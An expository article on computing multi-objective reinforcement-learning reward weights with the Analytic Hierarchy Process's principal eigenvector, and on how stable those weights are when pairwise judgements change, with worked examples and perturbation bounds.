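# Reward weights from the principal eigenvector and their stability under small changes in judgement

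## How pairwise judgements become reward weights

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the designer assigns to what happens at each step. A designer with several goals usually gives each goal its own reward, multiplies each reward by a weight and adds the results. One method of choosing the weights comes from decision analysis. The designer compares the goals two at a time ("safety matters three times as much as speed"), enters the answers in a square table, and uses the table's principal eigenvector as the weights.

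These judgements are rough. Someone who writes 3 today might as easily have written 4, and the two answers lead to different weights. An agent that learns from the new weights may behave exactly as before or completely differently.

### One reward from several goals

At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Training is a search for the policy with the largest expected total reward. Future rewards are usually discounted, so a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1.

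Suppose that a warehouse robot has separate reward components for safety, task speed and low energy use. A policy's component return is its expected discounted total for one component, before any weighting. A cautious policy may have a high component return for safety and a low one for speed, and a hasty policy the reverse. Neither policy is better on every component, so a standard learning algorithm, which maximises one number, cannot choose between them. *REMOR* (2025), which describes training a language model to write peer reviews, explains that the reward's several aspects had to be combined because the training algorithm needed one value.

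The common remedy is a weighted-sum reward, r = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + w3·r3, with positive weights that sum to one. *From Intents to Actions* (2026), on the automation of communication networks, describes it as a linear function that converts a vector of rewards into a scalar. Because expectations add, a policy's return under r is the same weighted sum of its component returns. The weights therefore act as exchange rates. With 0.6 on safety and 0.2 on speed, the agent will give up one unit of safety return for anything above three units of speed return (the units depend on how the designer scaled each component). Only the ratios matter, since doubling all the weights does not change the ranking of policies. *GDPO* (2026), on training language models with several rewards, describes such weighting as common practice for encoding priorities, but warns that new weights do not always produce the intended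 behaviour.

A designer can set the weights directly or infer them from choices. *REMOR* fitted one set of its weights to human preferences with variants of the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of which of two options a person will pick. The procedure in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) yields a polytope, a region of weight vectors that agree with the preferences people expressed. With pairwise ratios, the designer states how strong each preference is and obtains exactly one set of weights.

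### The Analytic Hierarchy Process

The standard method for turning such ratios into weights is the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which dates from 1977. In *Hard Mathematics Applied to Soft Decisions*, its inventor, Thomas Saaty, illustrates it with a family choosing a house by eight criteria, including size, neighbourhood and financing. The family first weighs the criteria against one another, then compares the candidate houses on each criterion, and finally combines the two sets of results. A reward designer needs only the first step.

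For each pair of criteria i and j, the decision-maker judges how many times as important i is as j. This judgement, a_ij, is an entry in the pairwise comparison matrix A. On Saaty's scale, 1 means equal importance, 3 moderately more, 5 strongly more, 7 very strongly more and 9 extremely more. Even numbers are for compromises, and decimals are also allowed. If safety is three times as important as speed, speed is one third as important as safety, so a_ji = 1/a_ij. Every criterion compared with itself scores 1. The decision-maker therefore needs to make only n(n − 1)/2 judgements for n criteria, which is 3 for the robot and 28 for the family.

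A matrix A of pairwise judgements is usually called consistent if a_ik = a_ij·a_jk for all i, j and k (Bozóki and Csató, 2026, *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method*). For example, if safety counts 3 times as much as speed, and speed 2 times as much as energy, then safety must count 6 times as much as energy. In a consistent matrix, a single set of weights w reproduces every judgement, with a_ij = w_i/w_j. Row i of the product Aw is then the sum of (w_i/w_j)·w_j over all j. Each of the n terms equals w_i, so Aw = nw. An eigenvector of a matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix only scales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The right weights for a consistent matrix are therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue n.

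Real judgements hardly ever fit together so well. Saaty's proposal is to keep the equation and let the stretching factor vary:

Aw = λmax·w

where λmax is the largest eigenvalue of A. The vector w that solves it, scaled to sum to one, holds the eigenvector weights, also known as priorities. There is an intuitive reading of the equation. The product a_ij·w_j is an estimate of the weight of criterion i by way of criterion j, "three times whatever speed gets". Each criterion has n such estimates, counting its own weight as one of them, and the equation makes every weight proportional to the average of its estimates. When the estimates agree exactly, λmax equals n.

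By the Perron-Frobenius theorem, every square matrix with only positive entries has a positive eigenvector, which is unique up to scale and whose eigenvalue exceeds all the others in absolute value. An inconsistent matrix therefore still has exactly one positive solution up to scale. Without this, the proposal would be of little use. To prove uniqueness, suppose that u and w are positive eigenvectors of A with eigenvalues μ and λ, where μ ≤ λ. Let t be the largest number for which u − t·w has no negative entries. At least one entry of u − t·w, say the i-th, is then zero. If u − t·w had any nonzero entry, every entry of A(u − t·w) would be positive, because all of A's entries are positive. But the i-th entry of A(u − t·w) is t·w_i·(μ − λ), which is zero or less. So u − t·w is zero, and u is a multiple of w.

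We can also compute the weights by starting from any positive vector, then repeatedly multiplying it by A and rescaling the result to sum to one. Each multiplication scales the component along w by λmax and the other components by less, because λmax is larger in magnitude than the other eigenvalues. The other components therefore shrink relative to the one along w, and the vector converges to the eigenvector weights.

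The geometric-mean method is an alternative to the eigenvector method that needs no iteration. It makes each weight proportional to the geometric mean of the corresponding matrix row, which is the n-th root of the product of the row's n entries. Bozóki and Csató describe the two methods as the most widely used. They note that the geometric mean has stronger axiomatic support, but that AHP mostly uses the eigenvector because Saaty recommended it. The two methods give the same weights for any consistent matrix and for any matrix with three criteria, but they can differ when an inconsistent matrix has four or more.

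Saaty's measure of how badly the judgements fit together starts from the ratios ε_ij = a_ij·w_j/w_i, each of which shows how far a judgement overshoots the ratio of the final weights. Every row of these ratios sums to λmax, so the whole table of them sums to n·λmax. The n entries on the diagonal equal 1, and the others come in pairs of the form x and 1/x, whose sum is never below 2 and equals 2 only when x = 1. It follows that λmax is at least n, with equality only for a consistent matrix. The consistency index is the excess, spread over n − 1:

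CI = (λmax − n)/(n − 1)

A higher consistency index (CI) means a less consistent matrix, so Bozóki and Csató prefer to call it an inconsistency index. To judge whether a value is large, Saaty filled 50,000 matrices of each size with random entries from the 1-to-9 scale and its reciprocals, and averaged their CIs. This average, called the random index, was 0.52 for three criteria and 0.89 for four. The consistency ratio (CR) is a matrix's CI divided by the random index for its size. By convention, a CR below 0.1 is acceptable, though Saaty recommends a stricter limit of 0.05 for three criteria.

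When the ratio is too high, the decision-maker reconsiders the judgement that fits worst. In the house example, the first matrix had a CR of 0.17. The largest ε came from the family's judgement that neighbourhood was 6 times as important as the general condition of the house. Saaty replaced the 6 with 1/2, which lowered the CR to 0.083.

### The weights of the warehouse robot

The robot's designer judges safety 3 times as important as speed and 5 times as important as energy, and speed twice as important as energy. With three criteria, the eigenvector weights equal the geometric-mean weights, so a pocket calculator is enough to compute them.

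| | Safety | Speed | Energy | Product of row | Cube root | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 2.466 | 0.648 |
| Speed | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 0.874 | 0.230 |
| Energy | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/10 | 0.464 | 0.122 |

The matrix is slightly inconsistent because the first and last judgements together imply that safety is worth 3 × 2 = 6 times energy, but the designer wrote 5. The weights spread this discrepancy of 6/5 evenly across the three judgements. The ratio of the safety weight to the speed weight is 2.82 instead of 3, speed to energy is 1.88 instead of 2, and safety to energy is 5.31 instead of 5. Each ratio differs from its judgement by the same factor, d = 1.063, the cube root of 6/5.

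This even division is also why the two methods agree for three criteria. With geometric-mean weights, the ratios ε in each row are 1, d and 1/d in some order, whatever the three judgements are. All the rows therefore have the same sum, which is the condition for the weights to be an eigenvector. That sum is the largest eigenvalue, so λmax = 1 + d + 1/d, or 3.0037 for the robot.

Repeated multiplication reaches the same weights. Starting from three equal weights, the first round gives 0.641, 0.238 and 0.121, the second gives 0.649, 0.230 and 0.122, and the third gives weights correct to three decimal places.

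The consistency index is 0.0037/2, or about 0.0018. Dividing it by Saaty's random index of 0.52 gives a CR of 0.0036. Wang and Rangaiah (2025), in *Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*, list an older Saaty value of 0.58, which many users still take from tables and which gives a CR of 0.0032. Both ratios are far below any threshold in use.

### Uses in reinforcement learning

Researchers have combined AHP with reinforcement learning in two ways. Some put the weights into the reward, where they define the agent's goal, so an unreliable judgement changes that goal. Others use AHP to pick or suggest actions and leave the reward, and therefore the goal, unchanged.

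*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Multi-Criteria Decision Support System for Textile Manufacturing* (He, Tran and colleagues, 2020) describes an early use of these weights in a reward. An agent searched for the best settings for fading the colour of fabric with ozone. It could raise, lower or keep each of four settings (water content, temperature, acidity and treatment time), and models fitted to 129 past trials predicted the resulting colour on four measures. Experts compared the four measures in pairs, which gave weights of 0.556, 0.249, 0.114 and 0.081, with a consistency ratio (CR) of 0.0386. At each step the reward was the weighted distance from the target colour before the action minus the weighted distance after it, so the agent earned most by correcting errors in colour depth, the measure with the largest weight.

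A much more recent application is the fine-tuning of language models. Training on open-ended requests often uses a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A second language model, the verifier, marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the share of criteria met. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) object in *Not All Criteria Matter* that an incorrect answer with a heading and a friendly closing can then outscore a correct one. For each request, they have a language model compare the criteria in pairs, and they use the principal eigenvector as the weights. The model sees each pair in both orders and picks the more important criterion, without rating how much more important it is. If its two answers agree, the matrix entry is a fixed ratio α in favour of the winner; otherwise it is 1. If the CR exceeds a set limit, the model compares all pairs again, given its earlier answers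 and reasons, and the new matrix replaces the old one only if its CR is lower.

Because the ratio is fixed, even judgements in perfect order count as inconsistent, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. If the robot's designer had said only that safety beats speed, speed beats energy and safety beats energy, and α were 3, the weights would be 0.584, 0.281 and 0.135. The CR would be about 0.12, above the usual limit, even though the designer's answers don't conflict. Yang and colleagues therefore treat the CR as a relative measure of contradiction, and choose both α and the limit separately for each benchmark.

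Their results favour the method. They trained three small Qwen models with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models, and compared several ways of weighting the same kind of rubric. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for answer length, was 16.7% before training, 19.1% after training with equal weights and 23.5% with eigenvector weights. For the strongest of the three models, the figures were 42.1%, 43.7% and 46.4%. A method that averages several sets of directly assigned weights did slightly better than eigenvector weights on one test of the smallest model. The comparison shows that the choice of weights can affect the trained agent, but not how much changing one judgement would affect it, because the sets of weights compared are entirely different.

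In the other line of work, the AHP helps choose the agent's actions. Katayama, Koshiishi and Narihisa (2004), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents with Analytic Hierarchy Process*, argued that learning agents act at random in their early stages, which is impractical outside a simulation. They gave their agents an AHP module containing basic human knowledge of the task, a pursuit game on a grid, so that the agents would take promising actions more often from the start. These agents learned faster at first than agents without the module and performed at least as well by the end.

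*RL+AHP* (Deb, Majhi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to mobile networks, where a device must choose between connecting to a large cell, to a small cell or through another device. AHP ranks these options by data rate, reliability, latency and jitter. A bandit algorithm, a simple learner that tries options and gradually favours those that work well, repeatedly selects the judgements in the criteria matrix according to the quality of service that results. It receives a penalty whenever the matrix fails the consistency check.

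That check is faulty in the published version. Deb and colleagues report largest eigenvalues of 3.98, 3.94 and 3.64 for matrices with four criteria, and 2.336 for a matrix that compares three options. These give negative consistency ratios, down to −0.57, which are impossible for a positive reciprocal matrix because its λmax is never below n. Rounding probably explains the small shortfalls. The matrix behind the −0.57 is not reciprocal. Its entry for the large cell against the small one is 0.5, so the reverse entry should be 2, but it is 0.6. All these matrices still pass the check because their negative ratios are below 0.1.

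The same paper computes its weights without an eigenvector. It divides each entry by the sum of its column and averages the results along each row. *COHERE* (Mangipudi, Boamah and colleagues, 2025) does the same and calls the method AHP, though it studies how devices switch between networks and involves no reinforcement learning. Wang and Rangaiah report that many applications use this approximation. He and colleagues describe their weights in terms of the principal eigenvector, but they print the formula for row geometric means, and the numbers in their table match it. The principal eigenvector of the textile matrix is 0.556, 0.249, 0.115 and 0.081, and none of their weights differs from the corresponding entry by more than 0.001, so the substitution was harmless in their case.

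The effect of the substitution depends on the matrix. For the robot, averaging the columns gives weights of 0.648, 0.230 and 0.122, the same as the eigenvector to three decimals. For a less consistent matrix of three criteria, with judgements of 3, 5 and 4 and a CR of 0.074, Wang and Rangaiah find eigenvector weights of 0.627, 0.280 and 0.094. Averaging the columns of that matrix gives 0.619, 0.284 and 0.096. Anyone reproducing published "AHP weights" or testing their stability first has to check which calculation produced them.

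## How far the weights move when a judgement changes

Suppose the robot's designer lowers the judgement of safety against speed from 3 to 2. The row products become 10, 1 and 1/10. The weight for safety falls from 0.648 to 0.595, while the weight for speed rises from 0.230 to 0.276 and the weight for energy from 0.122 to 0.128. The ratio of safety to speed falls from 2.82 to 2.15.

The judgement fell by a third, but the ratio of the weights fell by only 24%. The weight of energy rose by 5%, although the designer did not change either judgement about energy. A simple rule explains both effects.

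### Averaging the changes in a row

Judgements are ratios, so the natural measure of a change is the factor that multiplies the judgement, or the logarithm of that factor. A log-change of t multiplies a judgement by e^t. Lowering the judgement of safety against speed from 3 to 2 is a log-change of ln(2/3), about −0.405, and the reciprocal entry, speed against safety, then has a log-change of about +0.405. Let t_ij be the log-change of the judgement a_ij. Then t_ji = −t_ij and t_ii = 0.

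For geometric-mean weights the rule is exact. Before rescaling, the logarithm of such a weight is the average of the logarithms in its row, so its change is the average of the row's log-changes:

change in ln w_i = (t_i1 + t_i2 + … + t_in)/n

Rescaling divides every weight by the same number and leaves their ratios as they are.

Eigenvector weights follow the same rule to a first approximation if the original matrix is consistent. In that case a_ij = w_i/w_j, and the changed judgement is (w_i/w_j)·e^(t_ij). Write the new weights as w_i·e^(x_i), where x_i is the unknown log-change of weight i. Putting both into the eigenvector equation and dividing by w_i gives

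Σ_j e^(t_ij + x_j) = λmax·e^(x_i)

The old weights have dropped out. For small z, e^z is close to 1 + z. The largest eigenvalue stays at n to this order, because n is the lowest value it can take and a smooth function is flat at its minimum. The equation becomes

n + Σ_j t_ij + Σ_j x_j = n + n·x_i

so x_i is the average of row i's log-changes plus the average of all the x_j. The second average is the same for every criterion, and rescaling removes it.

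Luis Vargas (1983) proved the exact result behind this approximation in *Analysis of sensitivity of reciprocal matrices*. If the factors e^(t_ij) form a reciprocal matrix P, the new weights are proportional to the old weights multiplied, entry by entry, by the principal eigenvector of P. The theorem requires a consistent starting matrix unless there are three criteria. The robot's matrix is slightly inconsistent, but the rule is still exact because the matrix has three criteria. In P, the entry for safety against speed is 2/3, and the entries comparing energy with the other two criteria are 1. Its principal eigenvector is proportional to (0.874, 1.145, 1). Multiplying the old weights by these numbers and rescaling again gives 0.595, 0.276 and 0.128.

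### A change in one judgement

If only a_ij changes, and its logarithm changes by t, then ln w_i rises by t/n and ln w_j falls by t/n, so ln(w_i/w_j) changes by 2t/n. For the robot, this change is 2 × (−0.405)/3 = −0.270, which multiplies the ratio by 0.763 and lowers it from 2.82 to 2.15. With eight criteria, the same change in judgement would lower the ratio by only about 10%.

This damping occurs because the weights also depend on indirect comparisons. With geometric-mean weights, ln(w_i/w_j) is an average in which the direct judgement a_ij counts for 2/n and each of the n − 2 indirect comparisons, from i to some third criterion k and from k to j, counts for 1/n. Any one judgement therefore has less influence when there are more criteria.

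The other criteria keep their ratios to one another because their rows have not changed, but their weights still shift when the designer rescales the total to one. Safety is the heaviest criterion, so it loses more than speed gains, and rescaling then lifts all three weights a little. To first order, ln w_i changes by (1 − w_i + w_j)·t/n, ln w_j by −(1 + w_i − w_j)·t/n, and the logarithm of every other weight by −(w_i − w_j)·t/n. The robot's safety weight therefore falls by 8% and its speed weight rises by 20%. If no log-ratio moves by more than D, no weight moves by more than D/4 in absolute terms. Here D is 0.270, so no weight could have moved by more than 0.068, and the safety weight moved by 0.053.

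How good is the approximation when the change is large and there are more than three criteria? Farkas and Rózsa (1996), in *An Analysis of Rank Preservation and Reversal in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, studied a consistent matrix in which a single judgement, together with its reciprocal, is off by a factor δ. The largest eigenvalue is then the largest root of a cubic equation:

λ³ − n·λ² = (n − 2)·(δ + 1/δ − 2)

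Solving the eigenvector equation with this value shows that the ratio w_i/w_j is multiplied by

(λ − 1 + δ)/(λ − 1 + 1/δ)

With four criteria, doubling a judgement multiplies the ratio by 1.421, compared with 1.414 under the simple rule. Tripling it multiplies the ratio by 1.765, compared with 1.732. The eigenvector weights therefore move slightly more than the rule predicts, but the rule is accurate to within 2% for a threefold change. The gap becomes noticeable only at the extreme, where a ninefold change multiplies the ratio by 3.36 and the rule gives 3.

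Farkas and Rózsa also show that the weights of the remaining criteria stay exactly proportional to their old values, however large the single error is. They focus mainly on the two criteria being compared, whose order can swap.

### Changes in several judgements at once

A designer who is unsure of one answer is probably unsure of all of them. Let every judgement move by a log-change of at most t, in whichever direction does most to raise the ratio of i to j. The direct judgement then contributes 2t/n. Each of the n − 2 indirect comparisons contains two judgements and contributes another 2t/n. The log-ratio therefore moves by at most

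2t(n − 1)/n

which is 4t/3 for three criteria and approaches 2t as the number grows. The limit is exact for geometric-mean weights, and a first approximation for the eigenvector weights of a consistent matrix. Extra criteria give no protection against this worst case, which in fact gets slightly worse.

If each judgement in the robot example is wrong by a factor of 1.5, the ratio of the safety weight to the speed weight is lowest when safety against speed drops from 3 to 2, safety against energy drops from 5 to 3.33, and speed against energy rises from 2 to 3. The weights for safety, speed and energy are then 0.539, 0.328 and 0.133, and the ratio is 1.64, compared with 2.15 when only the safety-against-speed judgement changes.

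Such a conspiracy of errors is unlikely if the errors are independent. Suppose that each log-change is random, with mean zero and standard deviation s. The direct judgement enters the log-ratio with a coefficient of 2/n, and 2(n − 2) other judgements enter with a coefficient of 1/n or −1/n. The variance is the sum of the squared coefficients times s²:

[4 + 2(n − 2)]·s²/n² = 2s²/n

so the standard deviation of the log-ratio is s·√(2/n). For two criteria this is simply s, because there is only one judgement. For three it is 0.82s, and for eight it is half of s. If the robot's designer makes errors with s = 0.2, which corresponds to being off by a factor of about 1.22 in a typical case, the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 0.163. With normally distributed errors, about 95% of such designers would end up with a safety-to-speed ratio between 2.05 and 3.89.

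Averaging reduces independent errors because they partly cancel, but it does not reduce a bias shared by every comparison. For example, a designer who has just read about a warehouse accident may overstate safety by a factor e^b in every comparison. Then ln w rises by (n − 1)b/n for safety and falls by b/n for every other criterion, so safety gains b relative to each of them, however many there are.

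A simulation in *Relationship Between Priority Ratios Disturbances and Priority Estimation Errors* (Starczewski, 2016) gives a rough check on the random case. It drew true weights at random, built the corresponding consistent matrix, and multiplied each judgement by a random factor with mean 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. It then estimated the weights using geometric means. With five criteria, the median of the average relative error in the weights was about 7% at a standard deviation of 0.1 and 9% to 10% at 0.2. The shape of the error distribution (gamma, log-normal, truncated normal or uniform) made little difference, as one would expect from a rule that averages the errors.

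The size of the errors fits less well. The averaging rule alone predicts errors of roughly 3% in the first of these cases. Starczewski also rounded the judgements to Saaty's scale, which probably explains much of the excess, since the scale stops at 9 and the true ratios had no upper limit. The rounding may also explain why the errors mostly grew with the number of criteria, although the formula predicts that they should shrink. The mean errors were far above the medians, and a few samples had errors many times larger than the weights themselves. Starczewski suspects that the scale caused this too. A designer whose safety goal matters fifty times as much as energy cannot express that on a scale that ends at 9, however carefully they make each judgement.

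### Matrices that are already inconsistent

When there are four or more criteria and the matrix A is inconsistent, the simple average is only approximately right for eigenvector weights. The exact derivative also depends on the left eigenvectors of A, which are row vectors vᵀ satisfying vᵀA = λvᵀ. Let v be the left eigenvector for λmax, scaled so that vᵀw = 1. Let λ_k be the other eigenvalues, with right and left eigenvectors w_k and v_k scaled so that v_kᵀw_k = 1.

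An appendix to *Reduced Order Characterization of Nonlinear Oscillations Using an Adaptive Phase-Amplitude Coordinate Framework* (2023) sets out the first steps of the derivation. A small change dA in the matrix changes both sides of the equation Aw = λmax·w:

dA·w + A·dw = dλ·w + λmax·dw

Multiplying from the left by vᵀ makes the two terms with dw equal, so they cancel, and dλ = vᵀ·dA·w. Multiplying by v_kᵀ instead removes dλ, because v_kᵀw = 0, and gives the part of dw that lies along w_k. If the matrix has a full set of eigenvectors, adding up these parts gives

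dw = Σ_k [v_kᵀ·dA·w/(λmax − λ_k)]·w_k

plus some multiple of w, which rescaling takes care of. The entries of dA are a_ij·t_ij. *First-order Perturbation Theory for Eigenvalues and Eigenvectors* (2019) remarks that the formula for the eigenvalue is familiar to a wide scientific public and the one for the eigenvector mostly to specialists.

The denominators are the gaps between the largest eigenvalue and the others. The expansion breaks down when the two eigenvalues in a denominator coincide (*Spectral Methods in Complex Systems*, 2025). Saaty (2001), in *Decision-Making with the AHP*, gives an example of how far an eigenvalue can then move. An n-by-n matrix with ones just above the diagonal and zeros everywhere else has only zero eigenvalues. Putting a small number ε in the bottom left corner raises the largest eigenvalue to the n-th root of ε, which is 0.42 when n = 8 and ε = 0.001.

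A matrix of judgements avoids this problem because, by the Perron-Frobenius theorem, its largest eigenvalue is separate from the rest. In a consistent n × n matrix, the largest eigenvalue is n and the others are zero, so every gap is n, which gives the 1/n in the averaging rule. The robot's other two eigenvalues are −0.002 ± 0.105i, each 3.01 from λmax. Even with a wide gap, the weights can be sensitive to small changes in judgement. The matrix is not symmetric, so v_k and w_k may be nearly perpendicular, and scaling them so that v_kᵀw_k = 1 then makes the numerators large.

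There is a more readable version of the derivative. Divide Saaty's overshoot ratios ε_ij by λmax, so that the resulting positive numbers s_ij sum to one along each row. To first order,

x_i = Σ_j s_ij·(t_ij + x_j) − c

where the constant c is the same for all criteria. Each weight moves by a weighted average of the changes in its own judgements and in the weights it leans on. In a consistent matrix every s_ij is 1/n. In an inconsistent one, a judgement that overshoots counts for more than the others in its row.

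Bozóki and Csató give an example matrix with four criteria and the judgements a_12 = 2, a_13 = 4, a_14 = 7, a_23 = 3, a_24 = 2 and a_34 = 3. Its CR of 0.074 is within the usual limit. The eigenvector weights are 0.516, 0.263, 0.142 and 0.079. Raising a_12 from 2 to 3 changes them to 0.554, 0.233, 0.138 and 0.075. The ratio of the first weight to the second grows by a factor of 1.213, close to the 1.225 predicted by the simple rule. The rule predicts no change in the ratio of the third weight to the fourth, but that ratio rises by 1.9%. An unusually large part of the fourth criterion's weight comes from its comparison with the second, so the fourth weight falls when the second does.

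### A bound for changes of any size

Derivatives describe small changes, but a theorem by the mathematician Garrett Birkhoff covers large ones using the Hilbert distance. The Hilbert distance between two positive vectors u and w is the largest difference between ln(u_i/u_j) and ln(w_i/w_j) over all pairs i and j. It suits weights well because it ignores scaling and, between old and new weights, equals the largest change in any log-ratio.

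According to *Birkhoff's version of Hilbert's metric and its applications in analysis* (2013), Birkhoff and Hans Samelson independently found in the 1950s that this distance gives an elegant proof that positive eigenvectors exist. Multiplying two vectors by the same positive matrix brings them closer together, by a factor k below 1. *Consensus in non-commutative spaces* (2010) states the theorem with k = tanh(Δ/4), where Δ is the largest Hilbert distance between any two vectors after multiplication by the matrix. No smaller factor works for all vectors, as *Hilbert's projective metric in quantum information theory* (2011) notes. For practical use, *On the zero-temperature limit of one-dimensional Gibbs measures* (2007) has a formula in terms of the entries:

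k = (1 − Γ)/(1 + Γ)

where Γ is the smallest value of √(a_ij·a_kl/(a_il·a_kj)) over all choices of two rows and two columns.

We bound the change in the weights in three steps. Let w be the weights of A. Let A′ be a matrix whose judgements each differ from those in A by a log-change of at most t, and let w′ be its weights. Let D be the distance between w and w′.

1. Since w and w′ are eigenvectors, D is also the distance between Aw and A′w′. It is at most the distance from Aw to Aw′ plus the distance from Aw′ to A′w′.
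2. By Birkhoff's theorem, the first of these is at most k·D.
3. Each entry of A′w′ differs from the matching entry of Aw′ by a factor between e^(−t) and e^t, so the second is at most 2t.

Hence D ≤ k·D + 2t, or

D ≤ 2t/(1 − k)

In a consistent matrix the products a_ij·a_kl and a_il·a_kj are equal, so Γ = 1, k = 0 and the bound is 2t. This is close to the earlier worst case of 2t(n − 1)/n but, unlike it, holds for eigenvector weights for any t. As the judgements become less consistent, k grows. With three criteria, Γ depends only on how inconsistent the three judgements are. The robot's designer wrote a 5 where the other two judgements implied a 6, so Γ = √(5/6), k = 0.046 and the bound is 2.10t. Bozóki and Csató's matrix has k = 0.36 and a bound of 3.12t.

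These bounds always hold, but they are loose. The true limit for the robot is 1.33t. In the four-criterion example, the bound allowed a log-ratio to move by up to 1.27 when a_12 rose from 2 to 3, but the largest actual move was 0.19. The bound is loose partly because it allows all the judgements to change together. Even so, if every entry lies between 1/9 and 9, Γ is at least 1/81, so no log-ratio can move by more than 82t. This limit holds even for absurd matrices, though it is a poor estimate for any sensible one.

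### What counts as a small change

Eigenvector weights never change abruptly when a judgement changes slightly. Saaty reproduces a proof by Jerry Kazdan, a mathematician at the University of Pennsylvania, that an eigenvector varies smoothly with the entries of its matrix as long as its eigenvalue is not repeated. Some rival methods lack this property. Least squares selects the weights whose ratios are closest to the judgements in squared distance, and Saaty points out that it can have more than one solution. When two distant solutions are equally good, a slight change in one judgement can switch the result from one to the other.

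However, smoothness concerns arbitrarily small changes, which a designer who answers in whole numbers cannot make. Saaty calls a perturbation small when the factor ε_ij is close to one, and treats additive and multiplicative changes as interchangeable. But on the scale from 1 to 9, the same additive step can be a very different multiplicative change. Moving from 8 to 9 raises a judgement by an eighth, whereas moving from 1 to 2 doubles it.

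| Step on the scale | Factor on the judgement | Factor on the weight ratio, 3 criteria | Factor on the weight ratio, 8 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 2.00 | 1.59 | 1.19 |
| 2 to 3 | 1.50 | 1.31 | 1.11 |
| 4 to 5 | 1.25 | 1.16 | 1.06 |
| 8 to 9 | 1.13 | 1.08 | 1.03 |

The last column comes from the averaging rule, so it is approximate for eigenvector weights. The largest steps are at the bottom of the scale, where the designer considers the criteria nearly equal. A step down also changes the ratio by a larger factor than a step up. From 3, one step up multiplies the robot's safety-to-speed ratio by 1.21, to 3.42, and one step down divides it by 1.31.

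Even a doubled judgement is a small enough change for the averaging rule to be accurate, as Farkas and Rózsa's formula shows. But a single step near the bottom of the scale is often too large a change to leave the weights practically the same. The designer cannot be expected to avoid such steps. Saaty argues that people's judgement responds far better to large changes than to small ones, and that forcing very small corrections on a nearly consistent matrix would be arbitrary.

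For the robot, suppose each of the three answers could be one step off. At one extreme, the designer writes 2 for safety against speed, 4 for safety against energy and 3 for speed against energy, and the weights are 0.558, 0.320 and 0.122. At the other extreme, the answers are 4, 6 and 1, and the weights are 0.710, 0.155 and 0.135. Safety has the largest weight and energy the smallest in both cases. But the robot should give up a unit of safety return for anything above 1.75 units of speed return in the first case, and only for more than 4.58 units in the second.

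## What the consistency ratio shows about stability

After filling in the matrix, a designer usually computes its consistency ratio (CR). Ishizaka and Siraj (2020), in *Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks*, describe the common reading that a CR below 0.1 makes the weights safe to use. The designer may hope that such weights will hardly move when a judgement changes and that they are close to the right ones.

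A low CR does not make the weights less sensitive to changes in judgement. For geometric-mean weights, the averaging rule holds at any level of inconsistency, so lowering a judgement from 3 to 2 changes the ratio of the two weights by the same factor in a three-criterion matrix with a CR of 0.5 as in the robot's matrix. For eigenvector weights with four or more criteria, a CR near zero means that the weights follow that rule more closely, but it does not bring their response closer to zero.

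It is harder to tell whether a low CR shows that the weights are close to the right ones. Saaty argues that it does.

### The argument from near consistency

The argument has four steps:

1. The decision-maker has an underlying ratio scale in mind, and each judgement is an estimate of a true ratio on it.
2. Each judgement equals the true ratio times an error factor close to one.
3. A largest eigenvalue close to n is evidence that the errors are this small.
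4. When the errors are small, the principal eigenvector is close to the true weights.

Saaty states the assumption of an underlying scale in a later version of *Decision-Making with the AHP*. The assumption is plausible when there is something to measure. *A critical analysis of the eigenvalue method used to derive priorities* (Bana e Costa and Vansnick, 2008) discusses one of Saaty's tests, a matrix of judgements about the national products of seven countries. The eigenvector weights came very close to the countries' real shares. But a country has a national product whether or not anyone compares it with another. The importance of safety relative to speed has no such independent value, and a designer may form an opinion about it only when someone asks.

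The final step is sound, since eigenvector weights vary smoothly with the judgements. The argument is weak where it infers the size of the errors from the eigenvalue. Saaty proves that the ratios of the computed weights are close to the judgements if and only if λmax is close to n. This result compares the judgements with weights derived from them, not with the true weights. Small errors do imply near consistency, but nearly consistent judgements can still be far from the true ratios. Saaty's notation makes this easy to miss because he uses ε_ij both for a judgement's departure from the true ratio and for its departure from the computed one.

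Saaty does not want a CR of zero. He argues that judgement is approximate, so forcing it into exact agreement can distort it, and that people who could never contradict themselves would be like robots, unable to change their minds on new evidence. These arguments support allowing some inconsistency, but *Decision-Making with the AHP* does not derive the figure 0.1 from them.

Saaty also restricts what people should compare. *The Seven Pillars of the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Saaty, 1999) lists homogeneity among the method's foundations: the elements should be of similar size, and clustering extends the scale to those that are not. Suppose a designer thinks safety matters five times as much as speed, and speed five times as much as energy. Safety against energy should then be 25, but the scale stops at 9. With 9 entered instead, the matrix has a CR of 0.11 and fails, although the designer's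 views are perfectly consistent, and the safety-to-speed ratio comes out as 3.56 instead of 5. There is also a case for comparing only a few elements, since, as Ishizaka and Siraj point out, a decision-maker's attention is more likely to fluctuate as the number of items grows.

### The misfit behind the ratio

An identity in Saaty's paper leads to a simple reading of the consistency index (CI). Let ε_ij again be the factor by which a judgement overshoots the ratio of the computed weights. Then

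n·λmax − n² = Σ (ε_ij + 1/ε_ij − 2)

where the sum runs over all pairs with i < j. Let m_ij be the logarithm of ε_ij, the misfit that remains after fitting the weights. For small m, e^m + e^(−m) − 2 is close to m². Let S be the sum of m_ij² over all off-diagonal entries, which counts every pair twice. The right-hand side is then about S/2, and dividing both sides by n(n − 1) gives

CI ≈ S/(2n(n − 1))

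An n × n matrix has n(n − 1) off-diagonal entries, so the CI is half the average squared misfit. In the robot's matrix, every misfit is ln 1.063 = 0.061 in size, and half its square is 0.0018, which matches the CI found earlier.

According to the formula, a typical judgement at a CR of 0.1 differs from the ratio of the fitted weights by a factor of 1.38 with three criteria, 1.52 with four and about 1.7 with eight. This threshold is generous enough that the robot's designer could have entered any whole number from 3 to 9 for safety against energy and stayed below it, while the safety-to-speed ratio ranged from 2.38 to 3.43.

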